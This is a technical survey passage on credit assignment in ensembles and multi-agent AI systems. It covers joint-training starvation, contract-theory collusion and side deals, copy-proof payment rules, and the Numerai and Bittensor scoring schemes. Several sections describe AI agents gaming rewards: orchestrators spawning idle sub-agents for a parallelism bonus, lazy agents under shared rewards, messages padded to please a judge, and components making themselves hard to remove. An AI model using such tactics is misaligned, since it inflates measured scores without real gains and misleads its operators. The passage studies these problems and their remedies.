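| Llama 3.2-1B | 36.8 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 37.0 | 78.3 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 57.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.3 | 88.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |

Joint training was the least accurate method on all four models, and the smallest Llama learned nothing from it. The mixed loss did much better but was not meaningfully more accurate than independent training. It did produce better probabilities, with a lower combined log loss on new questions than independent training on every model except the smallest Llama.

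The Qwen models gained less from the mixed loss than the Llama models. This fits the theory, because the Qwen models gave the right answers higher probabilities before training. A member that gives the right answer a probability of at least κ always has a responsibility of at least κ/m. The models also differed in other ways, such as their training data.

Each setting was trained only once. The smallest Llama's accuracy was 70.8% with w = 0.2 but only 37.3% with w = 0.3, even though a larger w guarantees each member a larger share. Either single runs vary widely or something besides low responsibility caused the low accuracy at w = 0.3.

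On Qwen3-4B, joint training reached a combined log loss of 0.261 on the training questions, compared with 0.020 for the mixed loss and 0.004 for independent training. Joint training therefore did worst on the loss it was meant to minimize, and poor generalization can't explain this because these were training questions.

Joint training also produced direct signs of starvation. After joint training on Llama 3.2-3B, members had responsibilities below 0.01 in 31.8% of cases on three of the benchmarks, compared with 6.1% after training with the mixed loss. On one benchmark, three of the eight members each repeated a single answer for every question. When Lin and colleagues switched a jointly trained ensemble to the mixed loss a third of the way through training, its combined loss on the training questions fell below that of one that continued joint training.

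Going from 8 to 16 members made the problem worse for the jointly trained ensemble, raising its log loss on new questions from 0.610 to 0.960. With the mixed loss, the same increase lowered log loss slightly, from 0.427 to 0.390.

A small synthetic experiment suggests that the combined loss is still the right one to minimize if training can do so successfully. The task was to predict a yes-or-no label that was certain in two quarters of a square and equally likely to be yes or no in the other two. No single model of the kind used could fit this, but eight together could if they split into two groups of four with different rules. Under joint training, 14 of 24 runs got stuck before finding that split, and 9 were still stuck after training for five times as long. With the mixed loss at w = 0.01, all 24 runs found it quickly. But the jointly trained runs that succeeded ended with a lower log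 loss on new data, 0.362 compared with 0.376 for the mixed loss.

### Shared and competitive errors in 1991

Researchers met an early form of this problem in mixtures of experts. In such a system, a router decides how much weight each member, or expert, gets on each input. Earlier systems had trained the experts on the error of their weighted average. With g_j as the router's weight for expert j, that shared error is

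(y − Σ g_j·f_j)².

Each expert then had to cancel the error the others left, just as the model that correctly predicted 0 moved to −1. A change in one expert changed what all the others had to learn, and many experts ended up contributing to the prediction for each input.

In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton replaced this with a competitive error. The simplest version is

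Σ g_j·(y − f_j)².

Each expert now has to predict the whole target by itself, and the router learns to give more weight to experts that do it well. With equal weights, this is independent training. The version that worked best for them was

−log Σ g_j·exp(−(y − f_j)²/2),

which trains each expert in proportion to its responsibility. It has the same form as the combined loss that Lin and colleagues blame for starvation.

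Jacobs and colleagues wanted uneven shares so that each expert would specialize in the inputs it handled best. Their system had a router, which could keep an expert away from inputs it had never learned to handle. A plain ensemble has no router, so a member that has learned only some of the questions still counts fully in the average on all the others.

A router can also underuse some experts, so developers often penalize uneven use. Veselý and Jitaru include such a penalty in their experiments, which average the weights from several routers. Adding routers made the experts more diverse but individually less accurate. These effects partly offset each other, and the combined loss fell by at most about 10% on three of four tasks and changed little on the fourth.

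### A case where training on the average works

In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) dispute the collusion account because they got good results by training on averaged outputs. Their main task was to use half-second recordings of the brain's magnetic activity to identify which of 39 speech sounds a person was hearing. A single recording is very noisy, so they combined 100 recordings of brain activity for the same sound. The same network processed each recording separately and gave every sound a score. They averaged each sound's scores over the 100 recordings and calculated the loss from the averages.

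This method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.641, which is the success rate averaged over the different sounds so that common ones don't dominate. The winning model from a 2025 competition reached 0.467 when trained on the same data, but it had a different design. With the same network, averaging the recordings before processing them gave 0.565. Training on single recordings and averaging the predicted probabilities only at the end gave 0.113. This last result offers the closest comparison between joint and independent training, although the program also averages something different.

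Özdogan and colleagues use the error identity to argue that inflating diversity brings no gain when ensemble members are trained jointly. If the combined prediction stays the same, any increase in diversity comes with an equal increase in individual error, as in the move from 0 and 0 to +1 and −1. The argument is correct, but it doesn't rule out collusion, because offsets that bring no gain can still develop if nothing in the loss removes them.

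They also point out that the average individual error equals the combined error plus the diversity, so independent training penalizes members for disagreeing even when disagreement would improve their average. In their experiments, the network trained on single recordings of speech sounds gave its top choice a probability of only 0.08 on average. After training on averaged scores, this rose to 0.66. Its probabilities for single recordings were less reliable, but the averages were much more accurate.

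These results may not carry over to ordinary ensembles, because the "members" are repeated uses of one network. The network processes each recording without seeing the others in the group, so it can't give one member a permanent offset of +1 and another −1, the kind of offset that made up about half the diversity in the earlier experiments. One member also can't fall behind while the rest learn, because every recording updates the same weights.

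The ranking also reversed on one dataset, in which a person imagined saying digits. With groups of ten recordings, training on averaged scores reached 0.418, while training on single recordings and averaging afterwards reached 0.526. Overfitting may explain the reversal, since the dataset had only 10,000 training recordings, but Özdogan and colleagues did not test this.

### Telling the explanations apart

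If collusion is the main problem, joint training should reach a low combined loss on the training data but do badly on new data. If starvation is the main problem, the combined loss should be high even on the training data. The Qwen3-4B ensemble clearly shows the starvation pattern. The CIFAR ensembles show some of both, since they learned the training images more slowly and also had a larger gap on the test images.

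Responsibilities appear only when an ensemble averages its members' probabilities. When it averages numbers or raw scores, every member's output gets the same push, so a weak member isn't starved in this way. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training also did worse than independent training on the CIFAR images when they averaged scores, which starvation as Lin and colleagues define it can't account for.

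The mixed loss counters both problems, so its success doesn't show which one was responsible. With w = 0.1, two opposite offsets of size c add 0.1·c² to the loss, and every member still gets at least a tenth of an equal share of the training signal.

Removing members is more informative. If two members predict +1 and −1 for a target of 0, removing either one makes the ensemble worse. If two members give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, removing the second raises the combined probability from 0.455 to 0.9. The test is less clear when starved members have specialized, because each may still be the only one that answers certain questions correctly.

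Özdogan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the particular networks and tasks, rather than the combined loss. This explanation is harder to test because it doesn't specify which networks or tasks should fail. A useful experiment would train separate networks jointly on repeated recordings of the same sound. If they did as well as the single network, its success probably came from the repeated recordings. If they developed offsets or some of them stopped learning, the shared weights would be the better explanation. None of these researchers reports such an experiment.

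## Does rewarding the total encourage collusion or prevent it?

Collusion is coordination that raises the members' rewards without a matching gain in true performance. Jointly trained ensemble members can develop offsetting errors without coordinating, but firms that own components can coordinate on purpose, as can language-model agents that exchange messages and have their own rewards. Members who can pay one another will agree on whatever maximizes the sum of their rewards minus their costs. The sum of their rewards equals the total if the operator pays out the total, but it may not depend on the output at all if the operator pays each firm for beating the others.

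### Paying each firm for beating the others

In the earlier example, the four firms' efforts add up to the output in dollars, and an effort of e costs a firm e²/2 dollars. Suppose the operator can score each firm's work separately and pays each firm $1 plus its own contribution minus the average contribution of the other three. An extra unit of effort earns a firm an extra dollar, so each firm acting independently makes the efficient effort of 1 and clears 50 cents. But the four payments always add up to $4. If all four firms agree to do nothing, each clears the full $1, and the operator pays $4 for no output.

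The firms would have to enforce this agreement, because any one of them could gain 50 cents by secretly going back to work. In other cases, slacking together needs no enforcement. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) gives an example with two firms, each of which can work at a cost of $1. The operator pays $10 to a firm that succeeds when the other fails, and nothing otherwise. If both work, each has a 10% chance of being the only one to succeed and breaks even on average. If neither works, the chance is still 10%, and each earns $1 on average. A firm that worked while the other slacked would raise its chance to 15% but earn only 50 cents on average after costs. Both firms therefore earn more by slacking together than by both working, and neither gains by working alone.

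Doubling the bonus to $20 would make working at least as profitable as slacking, whatever the other firm does, but it would also double the operator's costs. Glover describes a cheaper remedy. Each firm predicts whether it will succeed and earns a tiny reward for being right, so it does better to predict success if it works and failure if it slacks. If one firm predicts failure, the other's bonus rises to slightly more than $20, which gives the other firm a reason to work. Slacking together is then no longer stable, and the operator never has to pay the larger bonus. This works only if each firm's success depends more on its own effort than on the other's.

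Operators have two good reasons to compare firms despite these problems. If a batch of questions is unusually hard, every firm's score falls, and comparing the scores cancels out the shared drop. Dividing a fixed bonus pool according to the comparison also makes the operator's own scoring more credible, because it can't save money by marking everyone down. However, a fixed pool pays out the same total whatever the firms do, so they can share it without working, or take turns doing the work.

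Comparison also gives each firm a reason to harm the others. Edward Lazear showed that narrowing the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's can reduce such sabotage, as Itoh (1991) discusses in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*. According to *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, Dai and Toikka found in their work on unknown actions that any contract that makes agents compete can leave the operator with nothing in the worst case, when one agent's actions can affect another's productivity.

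Paying each firm a share of the total removes these motives. No firm gains when another fails, and firms earn no reward to divide if they agree not to work.

### When coordination makes firms work harder

Coordination can even eliminate free-riding. Under equal shares of the total, each of the four firms made an effort of only 1/4. If the firms can see one another's efforts and make binding side deals, they will agree on the efficient effort of 1, because together they receive every dollar they produce. If only two of the four made a deal, they would agree on an effort of 1/2 each, because together they receive half of the output.

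Such deals help the operator only if the firms can see one another's efforts. Itoh (1990) proves this in *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing*, a working paper published as an article in 1993. Firms that can't see one another's efforts can only insure each other against bad luck, and a firm that has passed on part of its risk also gains less from its own effort. The operator could have built the same insurance into the original contract.

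If the agents can see one another's efforts perfectly, side deals can lower the cost of motivating them. Suppose two identical firms do separate tasks, and each task's score is the firm's effort plus independent noise with variance σ². If the operator pays each firm b for every point it scores, the variance of each firm's pay is b²σ². If the firms can make binding deals, the operator can instead pay each firm b/2 for every point that either of them scores. Together they still receive b per point, so they agree on the same efforts. But each firm's pay now averages two independent sources of noise, which halves its variance, so firms that dislike risk will accept lower average pay.

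This advantage shrinks when the same luck affects both firms. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in their scores. Under the best comparative rule, the variance of each firm's pay is

b²σ²·(1 − ρ²),

and under joint pay with side deals it is

b²σ²·(1 + ρ)/2.

For these two firms, joint pay is less risky if ρ is below 1/2. Holmström and Milgrom proved in *Regulating trade among agents* (1990) that such a threshold exists more generally, according to Itoh's 1991 survey. The operator has to choose between joint pay and comparing the firms. If the firms can make side deals, they will agree to slack, which defeats the comparison.

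Itoh's 1990 result requires the firms to be sufficiently alike when the operator sees only the total. A coalition divides the work in the way that is cheapest for its members, which may not be the division the operator would choose. Itoh also points out that firms that can see one another's efforts could report them. In theory, the operator could use these reports to achieve full efficiency without side deals. But it may be impossible to write contracts about effort that only the firms can observe, and firms that make side deals would also coordinate their reports.

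Side deals can save the operator money even when firms don't mind risk, if the operator can't charge them fees. In another of Glover's examples, two firms produce one result, and working costs each firm $1. The result succeeds 80% of the time if both work, 40% if one does and 30% if neither does. If the firms act separately, the operator has to offer each a success bonus of $1/(0.8 − 0.4) = $2.50. If they can make a binding agreement to work, the operator only has to make both working as attractive to them as neither working, which takes a bonus of $1/(0.8 − 0.3) = $2 each.

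### Repeated work in place of binding deals

Firms can rarely take each other to court over a secret agreement about effort, but if they work together repeatedly, each can threaten to slack after the other does. Let r be the rate at which they discount the next round's earnings. Working is worthwhile if the profit from working in every round is at least as large as the profit from slacking once and then having both firms slack forever. In the example, this takes a bonus of

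(1 + r) / (0.5 + 0.4·r).

At a discount rate of 10% per round, the bonus is $2.04, almost as low as with a binding deal. Components of a busy AI system may interact thousands of times a day, so the rate per round could be very small. But a threat works only if each firm can tell when the other has slacked.

In the last round of a contract with a known end, the firms have no future payoffs at risk. *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (Arya, Fellingham and Glover) shows that repeating a task can still allow weaker incentives. With two rounds, the operator can pay a bonus of $2 in the first and $2.50 in the second. A firm that slacks in the first round gains 20 cents. If the other firm responds by slacking in the second round, the first firm slacks too and loses 25 cents.

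Repetition works less well when one firm's effort can largely replace the other's. Suppose the result succeeds 70% of the time if only one firm works. With a bonus of $2, each firm earns 60 cents per round if both always work, but an average of 90 cents if they take turns. The operator needs a bonus of $5 to stop them from taking turns, which is still half the $10 it would need if the firms acted separately.

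Che and Yoo (2001) find in *Optimal Incentives for Teams* that when agents interact over the long term, the best incentive scheme resembles team pay. As Glover describes their result, joint pay is best when the agents are patient enough, even if the operator can see each agent's individual results. Joint pay lets each agent punish the other by slacking, because slacking lowers both agents' pay.

Shared luck again limits this benefit. In Glover's two-round version, some tasks are so easy that both firms succeed whatever they do. On the rest, a firm succeeds 90% of the time if it works and 80% if it doesn't. Working costs the firm $1. If 10% of tasks are easy, the best joint pay scheme costs the operator $15.59 per firm over the two rounds, compared with $18 for comparative pay. If 30% are easy, joint pay costs $20.82, while comparative pay still costs $18 because it never rewards a success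 that both firms share.

Evidence on executive pay offers some support for the theory of repeated teamwork. Glover reports a 2012 study by Li, who estimated how much executives would have to dislike risk for their pay to fit different theories. The estimates were most consistent under a theory of group incentives similar to that of Arya and colleagues. A theory with explicit side contracts did worse than theories of either group or individual incentives.

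Malenfant's game gives indirect evidence about language models. In pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol usually kept paying for its partner's information up to about the fee at which two agents with a binding deal would stop, even though the agents couldn't make binding deals. The game never rewarded an agent for beating its partner, so it doesn't show whether comparative rewards would lead the same models to collude.

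### The measured total as a shared target

A coalition that receives the total works to raise the measured total, whether or not the output improves. Suppose one of the four firms can spend 40 cents on a trick that adds $1 to the measured output but nothing to its real value. A firm acting alone with a quarter share would earn only 25 cents, so it wouldn't use the trick. The coalition would earn the whole dollar, so it would pay the firm to use it. The deal that raises each firm's effort from 1/4 to 1 therefore also makes the trick profitable.

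The operator could stop the trick by paying the firms slightly less than 40 cents per measured dollar. But the coalition would then lower each firm's effort to about 0.4, and the surplus would be about $1.28. If the operator pays the full measured total and tolerates the trick, the surplus is $1.60, although the operator overpays by $1 unless it charges fees. Correcting the measure would be better than either option.

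Firms may not need a deal to exploit such a gap. In an example from Glover's work with Anil Arya, two firms produce a result that is a failure, fair or good. The operator sees failures early and repairs them, so they then count as good. The table gives the percentage of results in each category.

| Firms working | Failure | Fair | Good before repair | Good after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
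| One | 30 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Neither | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

After repairs, the firms score highest on the operator's measure when neither works. Suppose working costs $1 and each firm receives $10 for a good result. Each firm earns an average of $5 if both work, $7 if neither does, and $4 if it works alone. A larger bonus for good results would make slacking more attractive.

An AI system could have the same problem if a person or a larger model fixes bad answers before the operator scores them. The simplest remedy is to base rewards on the score before repair. That isn't possible in Glover's example because the operator can't prove what it saw early. Arya and Glover instead propose giving the operator less detailed information, so that it no longer has a reason to step in and the firms can't count on a rescue.

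### Paying a member to fail

The all-or-nothing rule pays each of the four firms $1 if the total reaches $4, and gives the entire output to an outsider if it doesn't. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984 that side deals undermine it. The outsider receives nothing if everyone works, so it could gain by secretly paying one firm $2 to reduce its effort from 1 to 0.99. The outsider would then collect $3.99 and keep $1.99 after the bribe. The bribed firm would clear about $1.51 instead of 50 cents, and each of the other three would lose the 50 cents it spent on effort.

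*Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) proves that an outsider is useless if the contract bases payments on the output alone and the outsider can bribe a firm. The outsider and the bribed firm together receive whatever the other firms don't, so the payments always add up to the output and Holmström's original problem returns.

The proposed remedy is to let the outsider secretly report a firm that has made a side deal, so that whoever administers the contract can punish that firm. A firm that expects the outsider to report it has no reason to accept the bribe. The side deal can't require the outsider to stay silent, because nobody enforcing the deal can verify whether the outsider made a report. With this addition, full effort is an equilibrium again, as long as the firms have no better means of enforcing their secret deals than the official contract has.

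The administrator must also be incorruptible, though Baliga and Sjöström note that it could be a computer program. An operator that collects the forfeited output can't credibly fill this role, because it could ignore its own bribes when deciding whether to punish a bribed firm.

### Buying the supervisor's silence

Jean Tirole's 1986 model has an employer, a worker and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence of how productive the worker is. The supervisor can hide this evidence, so the worker has a reason to bribe the supervisor.

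Suppose the operator of the question-answering system pays the writer's owner an extra 10 cents for each question that needs a large model. The checker's owner sometimes finds proof that a question was easy. The writer's owner would pay up to 10 cents to keep that proof from the operator. The operator can outbid it by paying the checker's owner 10 cents for each proof, but this uses up everything the operator saves by not paying the writer's owner extra, unless it can cut the checker's regular fee by the same amount. A checker's owner that dislikes risk, or can't afford a low regular fee, will not accept the full cut.

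Itoh's 1991 survey explains that the employer in Tirole's model can design a contract that prevents such bribes, but still ends up worse off than if side deals were impossible. Sometimes the employer is better off doing without the supervisor's information and following a fixed rule. In the example, that would mean paying the same price for every question.

Glover contrasts Tirole's result with Itoh's. Side deals can help the operator when firms use what they know about one another to agree on effort, but they usually hurt when firms use it to decide what to report. If payment depends only on the total, the checker's owner has no report to sell, though whoever scores the total could still accept a bribe. Itoh also finds that an operator who pays on the total may not need a supervisor if similar firms can monitor one another and make side deals.

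### Making peers responsible for one another

Peers can also act as monitors. In *Individual accountability in teams*, Marx and Squintani (2009) consider an employer who can penalize a worker only after proving that this worker broke the contract. An operator with a separate contract for each supplier may face the same restriction. Suppose an answer is right only if the retriever's owner and the writer's owner both do their jobs properly, which costs each of them 6 cents. If the contracts require only good work, a wrong answer doesn't prove who was at fault, so the operator can't penalize either firm and both slack.

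Now suppose each contract also requires the firm to check the other's work, which costs 2 cents and always produces proof if the other firm slacked. If the answer is wrong and a firm can't show that the other slacked, it either slacked itself or failed to check. Both break the contract, so the operator can penalize the firm without knowing which it did. If the answer is right, both firms must have worked, and the operator can't tell whether they checked. Each firm therefore works and skips the check, and this is the only equilibrium if the penalty is more than 8 cents.

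If the operator did the checking itself, it would have to run and pay for at least some checks to make the threat credible. Under the peer scheme, both firms go back to slacking if a check can show that a firm worked but not that it slacked.

A firm that can't pay fines can lose at most its fee. If the fee is 8 cents or less, there may also be an equilibrium in which neither firm works and one of them collects proof against the other. In larger teams, every firm has to promise to check every other, so twenty firms would owe 380 checks. The firms would skip all of them, but if the law required the operator to pay for the work it assigned, the cost would grow roughly with the square of the team's size.

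Side deals can weaken this scheme too. With a penalty of 9 cents, both firms could slack and have the retriever's owner produce proof against the writer's owner. They would save 12 cents of effort and spend 11 cents on the check and the penalty, leaving a cent to share. A penalty of more than 10 cents removes this gain.

A 1997 experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter, cited by Marx and Squintani, gives some reason to doubt that unused checks are enough. Monitoring led people to work hard only if they thought it happened often.

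## How can a component game the division of credit?

An owner acting alone can raise its pay without improving the answers by working on whatever the rule measures. Equal shares depend only on the number of components, so an owner can earn more by entering more of them. If the question-answering system earns 80 cents per question, each of the three owners receives 26.7 cents. If the checker's owner registers its model as two components, one for names and one for dates, it collects two of four shares, or 40 cents, while accuracy stays the same.

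### Submitting the same model twice

Shapley values give nothing to a component that never adds anything, but they do reward a copy of a useful component, because the copy adds something in the orderings where it joins before the original. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, describe two sellers, A and B, who offer the same data and earn half each. If A also sells a copy, each of the three identical items earns a third, so A gets two thirds. The buyer pays the same total for the same accuracy, so A's extra sixth comes from B. The split would be the same if A and B owned interchangeable models and A added a copy.

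Difference rewards remove this motive, because interchangeable models all earn zero. But genuine backups also earn zero if the monitor ignores outages. Suppose two retrievers are each out of service 5% of the time, independently, and the system earns $1 per question whenever at least one works. Having both raises the success rate from 95% to 99.75%, so each has a difference reward of 4.75 cents per question. If the monitor tested only questions for which both were running, it would credit each with nothing, and both owners would have a reason to withdraw their retrievers.

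The opposite trick, splitting one model into two, does increase the owner's credit under difference rewards. The writer's difference reward is 80 points. If its owner replaces it with an outliner and a drafter that are useless without each other, each model earns 80 points and the owner gets 160. Under Shapley values, the same split raises the owner's credit from 58.3 points to 65.

### What a copy-proof rule costs

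A rule that looks only at scores can't distinguish a copy from an honest rival. Suppose the system is worth $1 if at least one of n interchangeable models is running, and let f(n) be the payment to each of them. Adding a copy brings an owner no gain only if

2·f(n + 1) ≤ f(n).

If a lone model earns the full dollar, two can earn at most 50 cents each, three at most 25 cents each, and the limit halves again with each added model. Together, n models receive at most n/2^(n−1) dollars, which is about 31 cents for five models. The other 69 cents goes unpaid even if each model belongs to a different, honest firm.

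The Banzhaf value reaches this limit exactly. It averages what a component adds over all possible sets of the others, counting every set equally. (The averages of 12.5, 57.5 and 7.5 points from switching components at random were Banzhaf values.) With two interchangeable models, A and B are each credited with half the score. If A adds a copy, all three models get a quarter, so A gains nothing, but B's credit drops from a half to a quarter. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) examines how far this family of rules, which includes Shapley values, resists copying when returns diminish.

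Agarwal and colleagues instead reduce a seller's Shapley value when its data resemble other sellers' data, a remedy that *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes as heuristic. Suppose each identical rival halves a model's credit. The two original models then get a quarter of the value each. If A adds a copy, the three get a twelfth each, so A's total falls from a quarter to a sixth. The rule now deters copying, but it leaves half the value unassigned even when nobody copies. It also needs a good measure of similarity. A copy that rewords its answers might pass as original, while two accurate models from different firms would look alike because both are usually right.

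If the operator knows who owns each model, a simpler remedy is to calculate credit for owners rather than models, so that copying or splitting a model doesn't change anyone's pay. This isn't possible in an open market with anonymous participants.

### Becoming hard to remove

A difference reward stays aligned with the total score only if the component can't affect the score the system would get without it. Suppose the retriever's owner switches from plain passages to its own compact format, and the operator retrains the writer to read it. The retrained writer relies more on the retriever and gets worse at answering from memory, so the system would score lower without the retriever.

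| Components running | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 40 | 25 |
| Retriever and writer | 60 | 58 |
| Writer and checker | 50 | 30 |
| All three | 80 | 78 |

The full system's score falls by 2 points, but the retriever's difference reward rises from 30 to 48, because the score without the retriever falls by 20. Shapley values don't help, because the retriever's Shapley value also rises, from 13.3 to 21.5.

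This example follows from the formula and isn't an observed case. The behavior is more likely from owners than from training programs. An ordinary training update treats the other components' weights as fixed, so it doesn't reward the retriever for how the writer later changes, but an owner can plan for those changes. The SHARP method comes closer to rewarding dependence directly, since its planner could earn a larger bonus by delegating steps it could have done itself.

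The operator could keep the old writer and use it to measure the score without the retriever. That score would stay at 50, and the retriever's reward would fall from 30 to 28, so the new format would no longer increase its reward. But the comparison becomes less realistic as the rest of the system changes. An easier precaution is to record both scores as well as their difference. A rising reward is suspicious if the total is flat and the score without the component is falling.

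### Bonuses for looking busy

Developers often reward visible activity because it gives a signal long before the final answer does. Moonshot trained the orchestrator of its Kimi system, which creates sub-agents and assigns their work, with the reward

r = r_perf + λ_1·r_parallel + λ_2·r_finish.

The reward has three terms. The first scores the final result, the second rewards speed gained by working in parallel, and the third rewards sub-agents for finishing. Suppose an orchestrator succeeds 80% of the time alone, and a crude version of the second term adds 0.2 whenever ten sub-agents run. Creating ten idle sub-agents then raises the average reward from 0.8 to 1.0.

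According to Zhang's survey of agent teams, Moonshot counters this with the finishing term and with a measure of steps that separates real parallel progress from padding. The finishing term isn't enough alone, because a sub-agent can easily finish a trivial task. Moonshot also reports reducing λ_1 and λ_2 to zero during training, which removes the incentive by the end. It hasn't published the schedule or enough detail for anyone else to test whether the remedy works.

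The survey lists five failure modes: idle sub-agents, lazy agents under a shared reward, messages padded to please a judge, needless tool calls, and a judge that drifts together with the model it scores. Zhang writes that published work has reported all five and directly measured at least two, but doesn't say which. The evidence is firmest for lazy agents because it includes the blank replies in the ReMA experiments. Zhang says padding has occurred in debates between models but gives no figures.

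For idle sub-agents and needless tool calls, the survey mainly cites countermeasures. For example, the training methods MATPO and Agent Lightning make the reward for a tool call depend on the final result. Such countermeasures show that developers expected the problem, but not how often it arises. The evidence on judges comes from benchmarks designed to detect drift. One method, CriticLean, trains its critic against a program that checks formal proofs, so it doesn't rely on another model's opinion.

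Zhang also suggests that methods with many extra rewards have smaller reported gains because each reward is another thing to exploit. He treats this as a hypothesis, since the methods had different baselines and tests.

### Letting components pay one another

A developer can avoid calculating credit by making components buy one another's work. John Holland designed such a market in the 1980s for classifier systems, which are programs made of many if-then rules that post messages for one another. In his "bucket brigade", a rule bids a fraction of its wealth for the right to act, and the bid goes to the rules whose messages made that rule applicable. The outside reward goes to the rules that are active when it arrives, so credit moves back along the chain of rules one step at a time over many runs.

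Suppose each rule in a chain bids 10% of its wealth and a successful run earns $1. The last rule's wealth grows to $10, where its bid equals its income. The rule before it receives that $1 bid on each run, so its wealth also grows to $10, and so on back to the start. A rule that only passes a message along ends up as wealthy as one that does essential work.

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, has stricter property rights than Holland's system, where agents could earn money merely by being active alongside useful ones. To prevent this, Baum let only one agent own the task at a time. Agents bid for the task, and the winner pays the previous owner, makes a change, and then either sells the task at the next auction or collects the outside reward.

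In such an auction, the price depends on who else bids. Suppose a draft is right 60% of the time, a checker can raise this to 80%, and a right answer earns $1. If the only other bidder would submit the draft unchanged, the checker pays about 60 cents and keeps 20 cents before costs, which is its difference reward. If a second owner enters an identical checker, bidding drives that margin down to the cost of checking, and the draft's writer gets the rest. Copying a rival is therefore worse for the rival than for the writer, and an owner gains nothing by entering a copy of its own model.

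The writer can still profit by making a draft look better than it is. If checkers bid more for confident drafts, a confidently worded mistake sells for a high price. Checkers that overpay eventually run out of money, but only after the system has given many wrong answers.

### Paying for the original part of a forecast

Numerai is a hedge fund that trades on stock forecasts from outside participants and reports managing about $700 million. Participants back their forecasts with stakes in its cryptocurrency, NMR, and Numerai combines the forecasts into a Meta Model, an average weighted by stake. Numerai pays participants more NMR for good scores and destroys part of their stake for bad ones. Numerai's *Staking* points out that nobody collects the destroyed tokens, so no outsider is paid when a participant fails.

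Numerai's first contribution score was a difference reward. It removed each participant from the Meta Model and measured the harm. The replacement, which Numerai defines in *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)*, subtracts the part of a forecast that the Meta Model already explains and scores the rest. If the forecast p, the Meta Model m and the actual outcome t all have the same scale, this amounts to

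MMC = corr(p, t) − corr(p, m)·corr(m, t).

Suppose the Meta Model's correlation with the outcome is 0.03. A forecast that has the same correlation with the outcome, and a correlation of 0.9 with the Meta Model, gets an MMC of 0.003. A less accurate forecast, with a correlation of 0.02 with the outcome and 0.3 with the Meta Model, gets 0.011. The current rule pays a fraction of the stake equal to 3 times the forecast's correlation with the outcome plus 15 times its MMC, so the more accurate forecast earns 13.5% of the stake and the less accurate one earns 22.5%.

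Splitting a stake between two copies of a forecast doesn't raise the payment, because Numerai pays in proportion to stake, not per model. A forecast identical to the Meta Model has an MMC of zero. Herding is a more realistic concern. A highly ranked participant warns in *Numerai* (2025) that many people already use most of the easy ready-made solutions, and calls this dangerous under MMC. As more stake backs similar forecasts, the Meta Model becomes more like them and their MMC shrinks, which discourages herding. One participant's warning doesn't show how common herding is.

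Numerai has changed the formula repeatedly. It once announced a plan to pay on MMC alone, to discourage poor models from staking. If the Meta Model is a plain weighted average, that plan would pay participants as a group almost nothing for a good combined forecast, because deviations from an average cancel and the stake-weighted sum of everyone's MMC is zero. The rule that took effect in January 2024 kept some pay for each forecast's own correlation. According to the notice reproduced in *Analysis of Numerai Changing Data and Staking Rules* (2024), Numerai returned to MMC from another measure, True Contribution, because MMC was more stable and participants could calculate it themselves.

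From November 6, 2026, Numerai plans to score forecasts after removing their exposure to certain common factors. It will also raise the maximum gain from 100% to 200% of a stake, while keeping the maximum loss at 100%. A participant could apparently exploit these limits by staking equal amounts on a forecast and its exact opposite. If the formula gives +150% for one and −150% for the other, the participant gains 150% on the first and loses only 100% on the second, although the two forecasts cancel out in the Meta Model. This strategy is inferred from the published formula, not from reported abuse, and it profits only when results go beyond 100%, which may be rare.

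A further rule, planned for November 14, reduces gains on forecasts that change a lot between rounds. The fraction of a gain that a participant keeps is

min(1, 2/(1 + exp(10·(c − 0.1)))),

where c measures the change. It is 54% at c = 0.2 and about 0.02% at c = 1. Someone who submitted new random forecasts every round would lose nearly all their winnings, but a steady pair of opposite forecasts would not.

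### Paying for agreement

Bittensor, a blockchain network for AI services, pays without measuring a combined output. Miners run models, validators score their work, and *Yuma Consensus* turns the scores into payments in the network's own token. For each miner, the network finds the highest score for which validators holding at least half the stake gave that score or higher, and lowers any score above it to that level. If validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the 0.9 becomes 0.5.

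Miners divide a fixed pool in proportion to the resulting scores, which can reward copying, as Shapley values can. If two miners are equally good, one could register a copy of itself and take two thirds of the pool, unless validators notice the duplicate or registration costs more than the copy earns.

The documented problem is copying by validators, who earn more when their scores agree with the consensus. Scoring miners costs money, but for a long time anyone could read validators' scores. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that many large validators calculated the likely consensus from those scores and submitted it as their own. They earned more per token staked than any single honest validator because their scores did not vary around the consensus as honest scores do.

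Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* described the network's remedy in December 2024, which was to hide new scores for a time. Copiers then see only old scores, which hurts them if the miners' performance has changed. Bittensor concedes that nothing can prevent copying when the ranking is stable, because old scores are then good enough.

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) simulated the remedy of delaying when copiers can see the consensus, using real scores from 30 subnets, the separate markets within the network. A copier with 5% of the stake always submitted the latest consensus it could see, with delays of up to 22.8 hours. A long enough delay pushed its return per token below the median validator's in 20 subnets, but no tested delay did so in the other ten. The return never fell to 82% of the median, the level at which the copier would do better to hand its stake to another validator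 and pay the standard 18% fee. These returns also leave out what a copier saves by not evaluating miners. With longer delays, new miners wait longer for recognition and may lose their places before they get it.

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed payments in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with their own stakes, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with a score called trust. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards stake more than quality. However, trust is the fraction of a miner's score that remains after the cut to the consensus. If all validators agree on a mediocre miner's score, that miner has full trust but low pay, so the weak correlation is little evidence of how the network rewards quality. Rewards also add to stakes, so the stronger correlation may partly reflect past success.

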